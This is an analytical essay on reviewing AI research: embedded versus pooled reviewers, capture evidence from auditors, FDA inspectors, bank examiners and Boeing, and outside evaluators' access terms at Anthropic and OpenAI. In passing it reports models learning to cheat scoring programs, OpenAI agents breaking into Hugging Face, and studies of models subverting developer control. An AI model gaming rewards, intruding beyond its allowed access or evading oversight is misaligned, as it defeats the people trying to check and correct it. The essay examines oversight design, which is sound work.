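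Fast approval is also safer when failures are obvious. If a bad release takes down a website, someone will know within minutes and can reverse it. A scoring program that receives the model's reasoning causes no outage, and a team could train on it for weeks without noticing. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, shows a similar problem in ordinary software. Developers who used AI produced changes faster, but often with less stability (Harvey, 2025, in *DORA 2025*). Google Cloud (2025) adds that more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong tests and quick feedback. Something quite similar happened to Anthropic's environments.

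### Four teams and four reviewers

Putting a reviewer in each team can make review slower, even if everyone works just as hard. In a hypothetical company, four research teams each send four requests a week, and four reviewers can each handle five requests a week. Requests arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long.

If each team has its own reviewer, the mean time from request to decision is one divided by the difference between the reviewer's pace and the rate of requests:

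$$\frac{1}{5-4} = 1 \text{ week}$$

If the four reviewers instead share a single queue, the total workload is the same, with 16 requests a week and room for 20. The mean time is now the length of a review plus the average wait. A standard result in queueing theory, the Erlang C formula, puts the chance that a new request has to wait at about 0.60, which gives:

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{0.60}{20-16} \approx 0.35 \text{ week}$$

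Reviewers in the shared pool answer in less than two working days on average, compared with five for the dedicated reviewers. When each team has its own reviewer, one may have nothing to do on a day when another has six requests waiting. In a pool, whoever is free takes the next request.

To match the pool, a dedicated reviewer would have to handle about 6.9 requests a week instead of five. Working 37% faster is a lot to expect from knowing the team, though it might be possible if reviewers normally spend most of a review working out what the team is trying to do. He could also match the pool at his old pace if he caught enough problems in conversation to cut the team's formal requests from four a week to about 2.1. It is more realistic to expect some of both. If he works 20% faster and prevents one request in four, the mean time falls to a third of a week.

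But those conversations take time. If he spends half a day a week in the team's meetings and they don't speed up his reviews, his pace falls to 4.5 requests a week and the mean time doubles to two weeks. When a reviewer is almost fully occupied, small changes in his pace have a large effect on how long requests take.

The example so far assumes that a reviewer in the pool understands every request the first time. Suppose instead that each look has a one in ten chance of sending the request back to the team with questions, and that the next look takes as long as the first. The pool's mean time rises to about 0.6 week, not counting the time the researcher takes to reply. If one in seven goes back, the pool takes about a week, no faster than four dedicated reviewers who never need to ask. If one in five goes back, the pool can't keep up. A company considering embedding could therefore start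 by counting how many of its requests go back for lack of context.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly one day, a dedicated reviewer would average 0.6 weeks instead of one, but the pool would still be faster. Real requests also bunch up before deadlines, which would slow both arrangements. Turnaround time doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, since a reviewer can be fast by approving everything unread.

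The example also suggests how many reviewers a company needs. The dedicated reviewer takes half a week on average to answer if he gets three requests a week instead of four, and two weeks if he gets 4.5. He answers quickly in large part because he has free time, so a manager who fills that time by giving him a second team will slow his answers.

The software firms in Black Duck's 2023 survey had one security specialist for every 75 developers. If each team in the example has ten researchers, a reviewer at that ratio would receive 30 requests a week and could handle five. Automated checks, champions and other colleagues would have to settle the other 25. Anthropic doesn't say how many people reviewed its environments. When it needed a lot of security work that April, it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily moved some researchers out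 of training teams. Reassigning people can clear a backlog, but a reassigned engineer may not recognize a faulty training environment.

A company could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by having two teams share two reviewers. In the example, this cuts the mean time to about 0.56 week, more than halfway from the dedicated reviewers' time to the full pool's, and each reviewer has only two teams to get to know. Sharing also helps when a reviewer is away. A team whose only reviewer takes a two-week holiday will have about eight requests waiting when he returns, or will have found a way to manage without him.

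## Does working inside a team bias the reviewer?

A reviewer who answers a team's requests within a morning may know the work very well, or may have stopped looking for reasons to refuse. Studies of factory auditors and government inspectors suggest that familiarity makes reviewers less strict, though the measured effects range from small to moderate, and none of these studies looked at AI research. Two well-documented cases, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and at Boeing, suggest that a reviewer's managers can matter as much as the team.

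### Three routes to capture

Capture can work through rewards, social ties or shared assumptions.

Rewards are the easiest source of bias to see. The research lead decides the champion's bonus, so she has an obvious reason to describe a faulty scoring program as minor cleanup. The embedded reviewer is paid by the head of risk, so he doesn't have that reason, but if he wants to become a researcher, his next job may depend on the lead whose training run he is reviewing. His reviews can soften without any dishonesty, because he could defend writing "fix before the run continues" in week two and "worth fixing when convenient" in week ten.

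Social ties can bias a reviewer even when nobody's career is at stake. Suppose he finds a fault on Friday evening, and reporting it would mean a colleague has to work through the weekend. She covered for him last month when his child was ill, so he asks her privately to fix it on Monday and leaves it out of his log. She probably will fix it, but no other team hears about it, and the risk function's records show no faults that week. He also has a respectable reason to be lenient, because he needs the team to keep telling him things, and people may stop mentioning small faults at lunch if he makes trouble over every one.

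Shared assumptions are harder to detect than pressure to keep quiet, because the reviewer sincerely thinks that nothing is wrong. For example, a team may always have blamed a bug in the scoring program when a score jumped overnight, and usually been right. After three months the reviewer blames the scoring program too, so he doesn't open the transcripts when the model really has learned to cheat. A reviewer who kept quiet under pressure might tell someone later, but this one doesn't know he missed anything, and changing who sets his pay wouldn't help with that.

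### Auditors who return to the same factory

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas suppliers often rely on private auditors to check working conditions in the factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The study counted the violations each audit recorded on a standard yes-or-no list that covered child labour, working hours, wages, safety and similar matters.

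They compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the results. They also allowed for how many times the company had already audited the factory, which matters because factories tend to improve. A second audit recorded about 0.9 fewer violations than the first, and a fourth recorded about 2.8 fewer. An auditor can only return at a second or later audit, so without this adjustment, returning auditors would have looked lenient because the factories had already improved.

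With these adjustments, auditors recorded 4% fewer violations when someone on their team had audited the factory before, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. They recorded 8% fewer, or 5.9, when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. The payment result fits the reward route and is about twice as large as the familiarity result.

The auditing company didn't assign auditors at random. Its managers said they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so they are less likely to have sent familiar auditors on the easier visits. Short and colleagues still call for field experiments, because some unrecorded difference could explain part of the gap.

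A harder problem is that nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A returning auditor may overlook new problems while checking the ones found last time, or may see them and leave them out to stay on good terms with the manager. The data don't show which. Earlier research on government inspectors, which Short and colleagues discuss, describes beginners as nit-picking and says that experienced inspectors let minor breaches go because they can judge which ones are dangerous. If returning auditors did the same, some of the missing 4% would reflect good judgement.

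General experience had the opposite effect from familiarity with one factory. In the published model, the expected number of violations changes with the years $t$ that the team's longest-serving member has worked at the auditing company, in proportion to

$$e^{0.07t-0.004t^2}$$

By this formula, a team whose most senior member has five years' service records about 20% more violations than one whose most senior member has one year. The gain levels off at around nine years. Training also raises the count, by about 0.14 violations per additional course.

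A company that wants strict reviewers therefore has to choose replacements carefully. Even after the 4% reduction for familiarity, an auditor with five years' experience who has seen the factory before would record about 15% more violations than a newcomer in their first year. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the coefficients are rounded and weaker auditors may leave the job early. But replacing a slightly biased reviewer who can recognize reward hacking with a new one who can't probably isn't an improvement.

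### Repeat inspections of medical-device plants

George Ball, who studies product quality at Indiana University, told Today's Medical Developments that product recalls are "hard to manipulate", which makes them a more objective measure than counts of violations. Companies have some say over when to recall a product, but recalls happen after the inspection is over.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with later recalls of medical devices. Their data covered 4,767 inspections, 2,863 recalls and 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. The FDA normally inspected a plant every two years. The researchers estimated how the recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at a given time, changed when the same investigator came back.

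A plant's inspection result reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was there for the first time, but became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of that plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the hazard of a recall was also 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had concluded. If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall over some period after a first visit, the chance would be about 12% after the second and 15% after the third.

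This makes it harder to believe that familiar inspectors merely ignore trivial problems. If they did, their verdicts should predict recalls at least as well as a newcomer's. Siemsen suggests in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that the plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator. So familiarity may change the behaviour of the people under review as well as the reviewer's. A research team could likewise learn which samples its reviewer always reads and take less care with the others.

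The researchers estimated that sending a different investigator each time would prevent about 100 recalls a year, roughly 20% of the total, for an extra $800,000 in travel. At about $8,000 per recall prevented, that looks cheap, but the estimate comes from their statistical model, and the FDA hadn't tested the policy in an experiment.

The study used existing records, so plants that had a third visit from the same investigator may have differed from other plants. If the FDA returned sooner to plants it was worried about, the same investigator would reach a third visit there more quickly, and those plants would have more recalls regardless of who inspected them. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

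Neither study compares an embedded reviewer with a visiting one. The FDA's investigator visited a given plant every couple of years, whereas an embedded reviewer spends more time with his team in a month than that investigator would spend at the plant in a decade. The embedded reviewer's loyalties might shift much further, and he would also learn far more about the work, so we can't assume the 4% and 57% figures apply to him.

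### What familiarity adds

Research on financial auditors better supports the idea that a reviewer needs time to become useful. When a company may not survive the coming year, its auditor is supposed to warn investors. Geiger and Raghunandan, in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (2002), studied companies that had gone bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have omitted this warning in their early years with a company than later. Carcello and Nagy, in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no sign that long relationships made fraud more likely.

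One explanation is that a new auditor doesn't yet know where to look. Another is that companies in trouble sometimes change auditors, so the new firm inherits a problem it didn't cause. Both studies also measured how long the audit firm had served the client, and the individuals doing the work may have changed several times in that period.

The evidence on individuals is less reassuring. Carey and Simnett, in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), found that partners who had long been in charge of the same Australian client were less likely to issue a warning about its survival. These results may differ because much of the useful knowledge stays in the firm's files and among its staff, while the friendship belongs to the partner. This is speculative, but if it is right, an AI company could keep much of what a reviewer has learned even after moving the reviewer.

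An embedded reviewer is therefore probably least biased toward the team, but also least useful, in the first few weeks. At some later point, growing closer to the team may harm the reviewer's judgment more than learning more about the work improves it. None of these studies shows when that happens, and audit relationships that last years are a poor guide to a two-month training run.

### Examiners stationed in banks

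Bank supervision is a closer parallel, and Anthropic has used the comparison for its outside evaluators. The New York Fed supervises several of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervision had failed. ProPublica reported that Beim worked with eight senior staff and interviewed dozens of employees, then delivered a confidential 27-page report in 2009. It became public two years later among hundreds of documents from the official inquiry into the crisis.

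Beim's report described examiners who were too deferential to banks. According to Bloomberg News, the report said the examiners depended on good relationships with bankers to do their work and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

But the report was just as critical of the New York Fed's own offices. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who sought consensus and put each finding through so many layers of checking that little of it remained. Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire people who would ask awkward questions, and to assess managers' staff partly on their willingness to disagree.

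At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in November 2014, published as *Regulatory Capture* (2015), he later agreed with a senator's summary of three pressures on an examiner. An examiner worries about how supervisors will treat her, may hope for a much better-paid job at a bank, and needs bankers to explain what their figures mean. The need for explanations is the hardest to remove, because it is also the reason for putting someone inside the organization. An AI company could raise its reviewers' pay, but they would still need a researcher to explain why a training run's settings changed.

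#### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

After the crisis, the New York Fed began stationing risk specialists permanently inside the biggest banks. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, joined as one of them in October 2011 and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. She reported to managers among the risk specialists but also had to answer to Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at the bank. She worried about what she saw and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

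ProPublica used the recordings to describe how the team handled a deal between Goldman and Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to show regulators it had enough capital. Santander would transfer shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. The transfer reduced the capital Santander needed, and Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He told his team the deal was "legal but shady" and that he wanted to keep Goldman nervous about it.

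Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team asked about it, a Goldman executive said the clause was there for the bank's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard and that Goldman might be less willing to disclose such deals in future. Segarra also pointed out that Goldman might not have done the recommended anti-money-laundering checks but, according to ProPublica, the group ignored her.

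Her most serious dispute was over whether Goldman had a policy for handling conflicts of interest, and she concluded that it didn't. In a 40-minute meeting, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change that conclusion. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. The New York Fed fired her the following week, after seven months in the job. A judge threw out her retaliation suit because the facts didn't fit the law she had relied on, without deciding whether she was right.

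The New York Fed (2014) said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. It told ProPublica that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and some of her colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. At the Senate hearing, Dudley said the public had heard about ten minutes of the 46 hours. He said his staff had examined the Santander deal thoroughly and had made Goldman correct any suggestion that the New York Fed had approved it. He also said its lawyers considered the deal legal and Spain's central bank had no objection.

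Dudley said senior supervisors believed that Goldman had a conflicts policy. Truthout reported that a high-level Federal Reserve committee had overruled Segarra, and that Dudley didn't explain what evidence the committee had considered. Goldman called her concerns off base, according to NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, but it changed its conflicts policy after the story appeared.

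The public record doesn't settle whether Segarra's finding was correct or why she lost her job, but it does show that she raised a concern and met resistance from her own organisation. On paper she was well protected from Goldman, which neither paid nor appraised her. A company that gives its embedded reviewers a separate reporting line should therefore ask whether the people at the top of that line want to hear bad news.

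Her case also shows how hard it is to tell capture from expertise. She had worked at other banks and contradicted colleagues who had a more favorable view of Goldman's compliance. Those colleagues may have grown too comfortable at Goldman, or they may have known things about it that a newcomer didn't.

A warning can also fail without anyone being captured. In 2009 a team of experts from across the Federal Reserve System recommended a full examination of a JPMorgan unit. The New York Fed didn't carry it out, and in 2012 the unit's trades lost the bank about $6 billion. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told senators that staff had too much other work. That excuse is believable, and an overworked risk team at an AI company could easily offer the same one.

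#### What the regulators changed

Some reforms came before Segarra's recordings and some after. By 2014, according to Dudley, a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System made the important decisions about the largest banks, and only three of its 16 members came from the New York Fed. Examiners compared banks with each other more often, spent more time at headquarters, and were appraised partly on whether they spoke up. The New York Fed kept its rule that examiners move to another institution after three to five years.

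Beim doubted that the committee would help much. He thought the New York Fed already had plenty of people checking each other's conclusions and too few who thought for themselves. After the recordings came out, the Federal Reserve began two reviews, including one of whether decision-makers could learn of disagreements within an examination team, according to American Banker. American Banker also reported that the Federal Reserve later announced changes to how it supervised the largest banks, which the head of its supervision division expected to do much to address concerns about capture.

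The rules on future jobs remained fairly weak. Senior examiners had to wait a year before working for a bank they had supervised, but more junior ones could go immediately. Beim wanted a three-year ban on working for any bank, because examiners who hope for a job in banking have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, objected that examiners who could never afford to leave would become a permanent bureaucracy. A similar ban in AI would be hard on safety specialists, who would have few other places to use their skills after leaving a company.

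Other regulators had similar difficulties. According to Mondaq's summary, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation lacked a proper process for deciding when to check the past work of examiners leaving for jobs at banks it regulated.

Dudley suggested judging his staff by the banks' improved strength since the crisis. But banks also had to meet stricter capital rules in those years, which could have made them safer even if their examiners were as deferential as before. A fairer test would compare what examiners found, and what their superiors did about it, before and after each reform.

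### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates part of that work to the manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these authorised representatives were engineers who checked designs against the FAA's rules. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed such engineers and they reported to its staff, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. Their position was much like that of champions who approve their own teams' work, except that they signed with the government's authority.

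The 737 MAX's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings activated it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its Democratic majority staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

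A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are high for people who were supposed to sign on the regulator's behalf. They don't show how often anyone gave in to pressure, and they may be skewed because people who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply, or too nervous to reply.

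The committee concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest and described several occasions when representatives kept important information from the FAA. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or didn't investigate them properly, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA. The representative had the knowledge expected of an insider, but shared the concerns only with people who had a reason to keep the program on schedule.

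An earlier case looks more like shared assumptions than pressure. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification and training work, so they proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. The representative may have felt pressure, but may equally have seen the label as a harmless technicality, as any other Boeing engineer might.

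The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists, including in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. If the representative had gone to the FAA in 2016, a specialist there might have agreed and still been overruled.

A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, however, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and should continue, with improvements. Manufacturers had certified many safe aircraft this way, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the work itself. The crashes are strong evidence that delegation could fail disastrously, but they can't show that it failed more often than full FAA review would have.

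Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a law passed in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative individually and give representatives advisers they can contact directly. The law also bans managers from interfering with representatives and allows fines for those who do. In February 2024, about five years after the second crash, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

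### Noticing, reporting and acting

These cases went wrong at different points. An invented calculation helps to separate them. For a review to stop a serious problem, the reviewer has to notice it, report it to someone who can act, and persuade that person to act:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose a distant gate reviewer notices 40% of serious problems and reports nearly all of those, while an embedded reviewer notices 70% but reports only 60% of those. Suppose also that managers act on 90% of the reports from either reviewer.

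| | Noticed | Reported | Acted on | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant gate | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Embedded reviewer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The embedded reviewer is slightly better than the gate, but the advantage disappears if his chance of reporting falls below about 0.54 ($0.40 \times 0.95 / 0.70$). It also disappears if he starts to see risk as the team does and notices fewer than 63% of the problems. Smaller losses in both are enough to bring him level with the gate, such as a 5% fall in each, from 0.70 to 0.665 for noticing and from 0.60 to 0.57 for reporting.

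The two arrangements would also fail in different ways. Of 100 serious problems, the gate reviewer would not notice 60 and keep quiet about two, while the embedded reviewer would not notice 30 and keep quiet about 28. Investigators looking into accidents would therefore find far more cases under embedding in which someone had known about the problem, as they did at Boeing. The company might then conclude that embedding had made it less safe, even though embedding had stopped more problems overall.

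The 60% figure is deliberately pessimistic. If the factory auditors' 4% reduction came entirely from reporting and applied equally to an embedded reviewer, his reporting rate would fall from the gate's 95% to about 91%, and he would stop 57 problems in 100. Embedding would then be clearly better than the gate. But daily contact with a team may well have a much larger effect than a second visit to a factory, and nobody has measured how much larger.

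It is convenient but doubtful to assume that managers are equally likely to act on either reviewer's report. Researchers may take an embedded reviewer's objection more seriously because he understands the experiment. Senior managers may take it less seriously because it comes from one person in one team and contradicts a research lead they trust. With the other figures unchanged, the embedded reviewer loses his advantage if managers act on fewer than 81% of his reports. If Segarra's finding was correct, the failure came at this last step, when managers did not act on it.

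Researchers have measured some of these quantities elsewhere, but rarely separately. Short and colleagues measured changes in the number of recorded violations, which combines noticing and reporting and gives no absolute rate for either. Ball and colleagues measured what happened after the inspection, which is closer to what matters but further from the reviewer's decisions. The Boeing survey measured fear of reporting pressure, but people may report despite that fear, or not report simply because they see nothing to report.

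Hospital data come closer to giving an absolute reporting rate. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department identified events that had harmed Medicare patients and found that hospitals' own incident systems had recorded about 14% of them. For most of the rest, staff hadn't regarded the event as something to report, which suggests that shared assumptions may hide more harm than fear does. These were nurses and doctors with patients to look after, so a full-time reviewer should do considerably better.

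No published study has measured how likely embedded reviewers in AI research are to notice problems, how likely they are to report them, or how likely managers are to act on those reports. An AI company could calculate the last of these from its own records if its reviewers logged each serious concern and what managers did about it. Noticing and reporting are harder to measure because the log would omit both the problems reviewers missed and the ones they kept quiet about. The company could plant harmless faults in training environments that are not yet in use, count how many its reviewers report, and ask afterwards which others they had seen. It would have to guarantee that reviewers would not be penalized for admitting they had kept quiet, and they would have to trust that guarantee.

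## What have outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI been allowed to do?

An embedded reviewer who disagrees with a research lead can appeal to the head of risk, but all three work for the company. Embedded outside evaluators have a different employer, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several of them in. This begins to test whether someone can know what an insider knows without depending on the company for a salary. So far there is much more evidence about what the companies will permit than about what the evaluators find.

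### From the pledges to the agreements

AI companies already used outside testers, often on restrictive terms. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results, which disclosed these terms (METR, 2026). Access to unreleased models had begun to widen by then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought.

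OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the details increased pressure for closer scrutiny. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

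Anthropic then named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation and is also a business partner of Accenture. Even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, their parent company has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Despite the promise about publication, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. They said the companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

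Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

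Evaluators had meanwhile issued their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much freer terms than it had reportedly sought ten days earlier. According to CNA, METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining model behaviour; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

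### The terms compared

The table puts the arrangements side by side. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Evaluator | People and time | Scope | Access to staff and tools | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | – | Includes observing models during training | Comparable to an employee's; can talk directly to staff | Anthropic pays | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms |
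| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Office space, company hardware, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR funds its own work | No prior approval; limited redactions for matters such as customer data, privileged information and some model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Agreed models, code and training data; staff whom OpenAI selects | – | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
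| METR at OpenAI | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and transcripts | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
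| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction in the table. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that Transluce can publish only results about released models. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased model deceives users in a way that OpenAI's own tests miss, the committee will know, but the public could find out only if a released model has the same fault.

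That is a large exception, because testing unreleased models is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before anyone outside can test it.

The same agreement gives Transluce a better way to escalate disputes than many employees have. Transluce takes a dispute about access or redaction first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. If that doesn't work, it may approach the committee directly.

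Goodfire's role looks least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The AI commentator Zvi thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be very useful, but if Goodfire helps debug a training run and later reports on how safe the resulting model is, it will be reviewing its own work.

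METR's terms at Anthropic look considerably more generous than anything OpenAI agreed to, especially because they cover incidents and safety practices as well as models. How generous they are in practice depends on the redactions. Customer data and legally privileged material seem easy to separate from a safety finding, but details of a model's architecture might be part of the explanation for a risk.

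### Short of employee access

Few people outside OpenAI seem to think its terms match Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. By her reading, only two of the four organisations can talk to employees.

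Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he objects that all the pilots are short and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had wanted to analyse the company's internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

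Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest version of the complaint, arguing that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the evaluators examine or let it set different terms for each evaluator. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can check most of the article's argument against the evaluators' own announcements.

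OpenAI says it agrees a scope with each evaluator in advance because access depends on what each evaluation needs. It says its protocols, developed with the evaluators' input, balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

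OpenAI also says that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement several AI companies signed with President Trump in September, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. That may well be true, because the one-page accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it. Altman's promise of employee-like access was more specific, so meeting the accord doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise.

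The concern about security has a real basis. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, and a careless remark could be worth a lot of money to either. In August METR disclosed that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company about to show it unreleased models would reasonably want to discuss the incidents first.

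There is also a decent scientific case for a defined scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo will examine one such claim at OpenAI, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. A team can decide in advance what evidence would refute that claim, and readers can later check whether the team looked for it. Without a defined scope, an evaluator might spend months reading transcripts and be unable to say what they prove.

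But a list of claims can miss a fault that nobody anticipated, such as Anthropic's accidental exposure of its model's reasoning to the scoring process. An evaluator could reasonably accept a defined question if they were also free to investigate and publish whatever else they noticed. OpenAI's terms allow much less of this. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

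### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, so restrictions on those conversations matter. Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has selected and can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch. NPR reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

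Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher in the lunch queue that her team dismissed three monitoring alerts last week to meet a deadline. If she isn't on OpenAI's list, the researcher has to stop her and bring OpenAI in, and she would probably decide that continuing wasn't worth it. If she is on the list, Apollo can hear her out, but it can publish her account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo might find the three alerts in the records of flagged behaviour it has access to. If OpenAI refuses to confirm her account, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

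A rule like this prevents some mistakes, because employees repeat rumours and an engineer may not know that a colleague reopened the alerts the next morning. Requiring confirmation before publication is therefore fairly sensible. It is harder to justify telling the company that an unlisted employee has approached an evaluator before anyone knows what she wanted to say. The evaluator can check a rumour later, but an employee may not give a warning at all if the company will be told she came forward.

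OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes this a bigger worry. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the ostensible reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether that was justified. The answer depends on what they shared and with whom. Most companies would have considered dismissing them for passing on secrets they had no right to share, but if they told investigators something the investigators needed to know, OpenAI would have punished the candour that embedded evaluation depends on.

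The dismissals may affect other employees the same way whichever explanation is right. Employees have reason to say less if they see three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators and aren't sure what was allowed. Zvi also thinks the dismissals could have a chilling effect, given the new limits on conversation.

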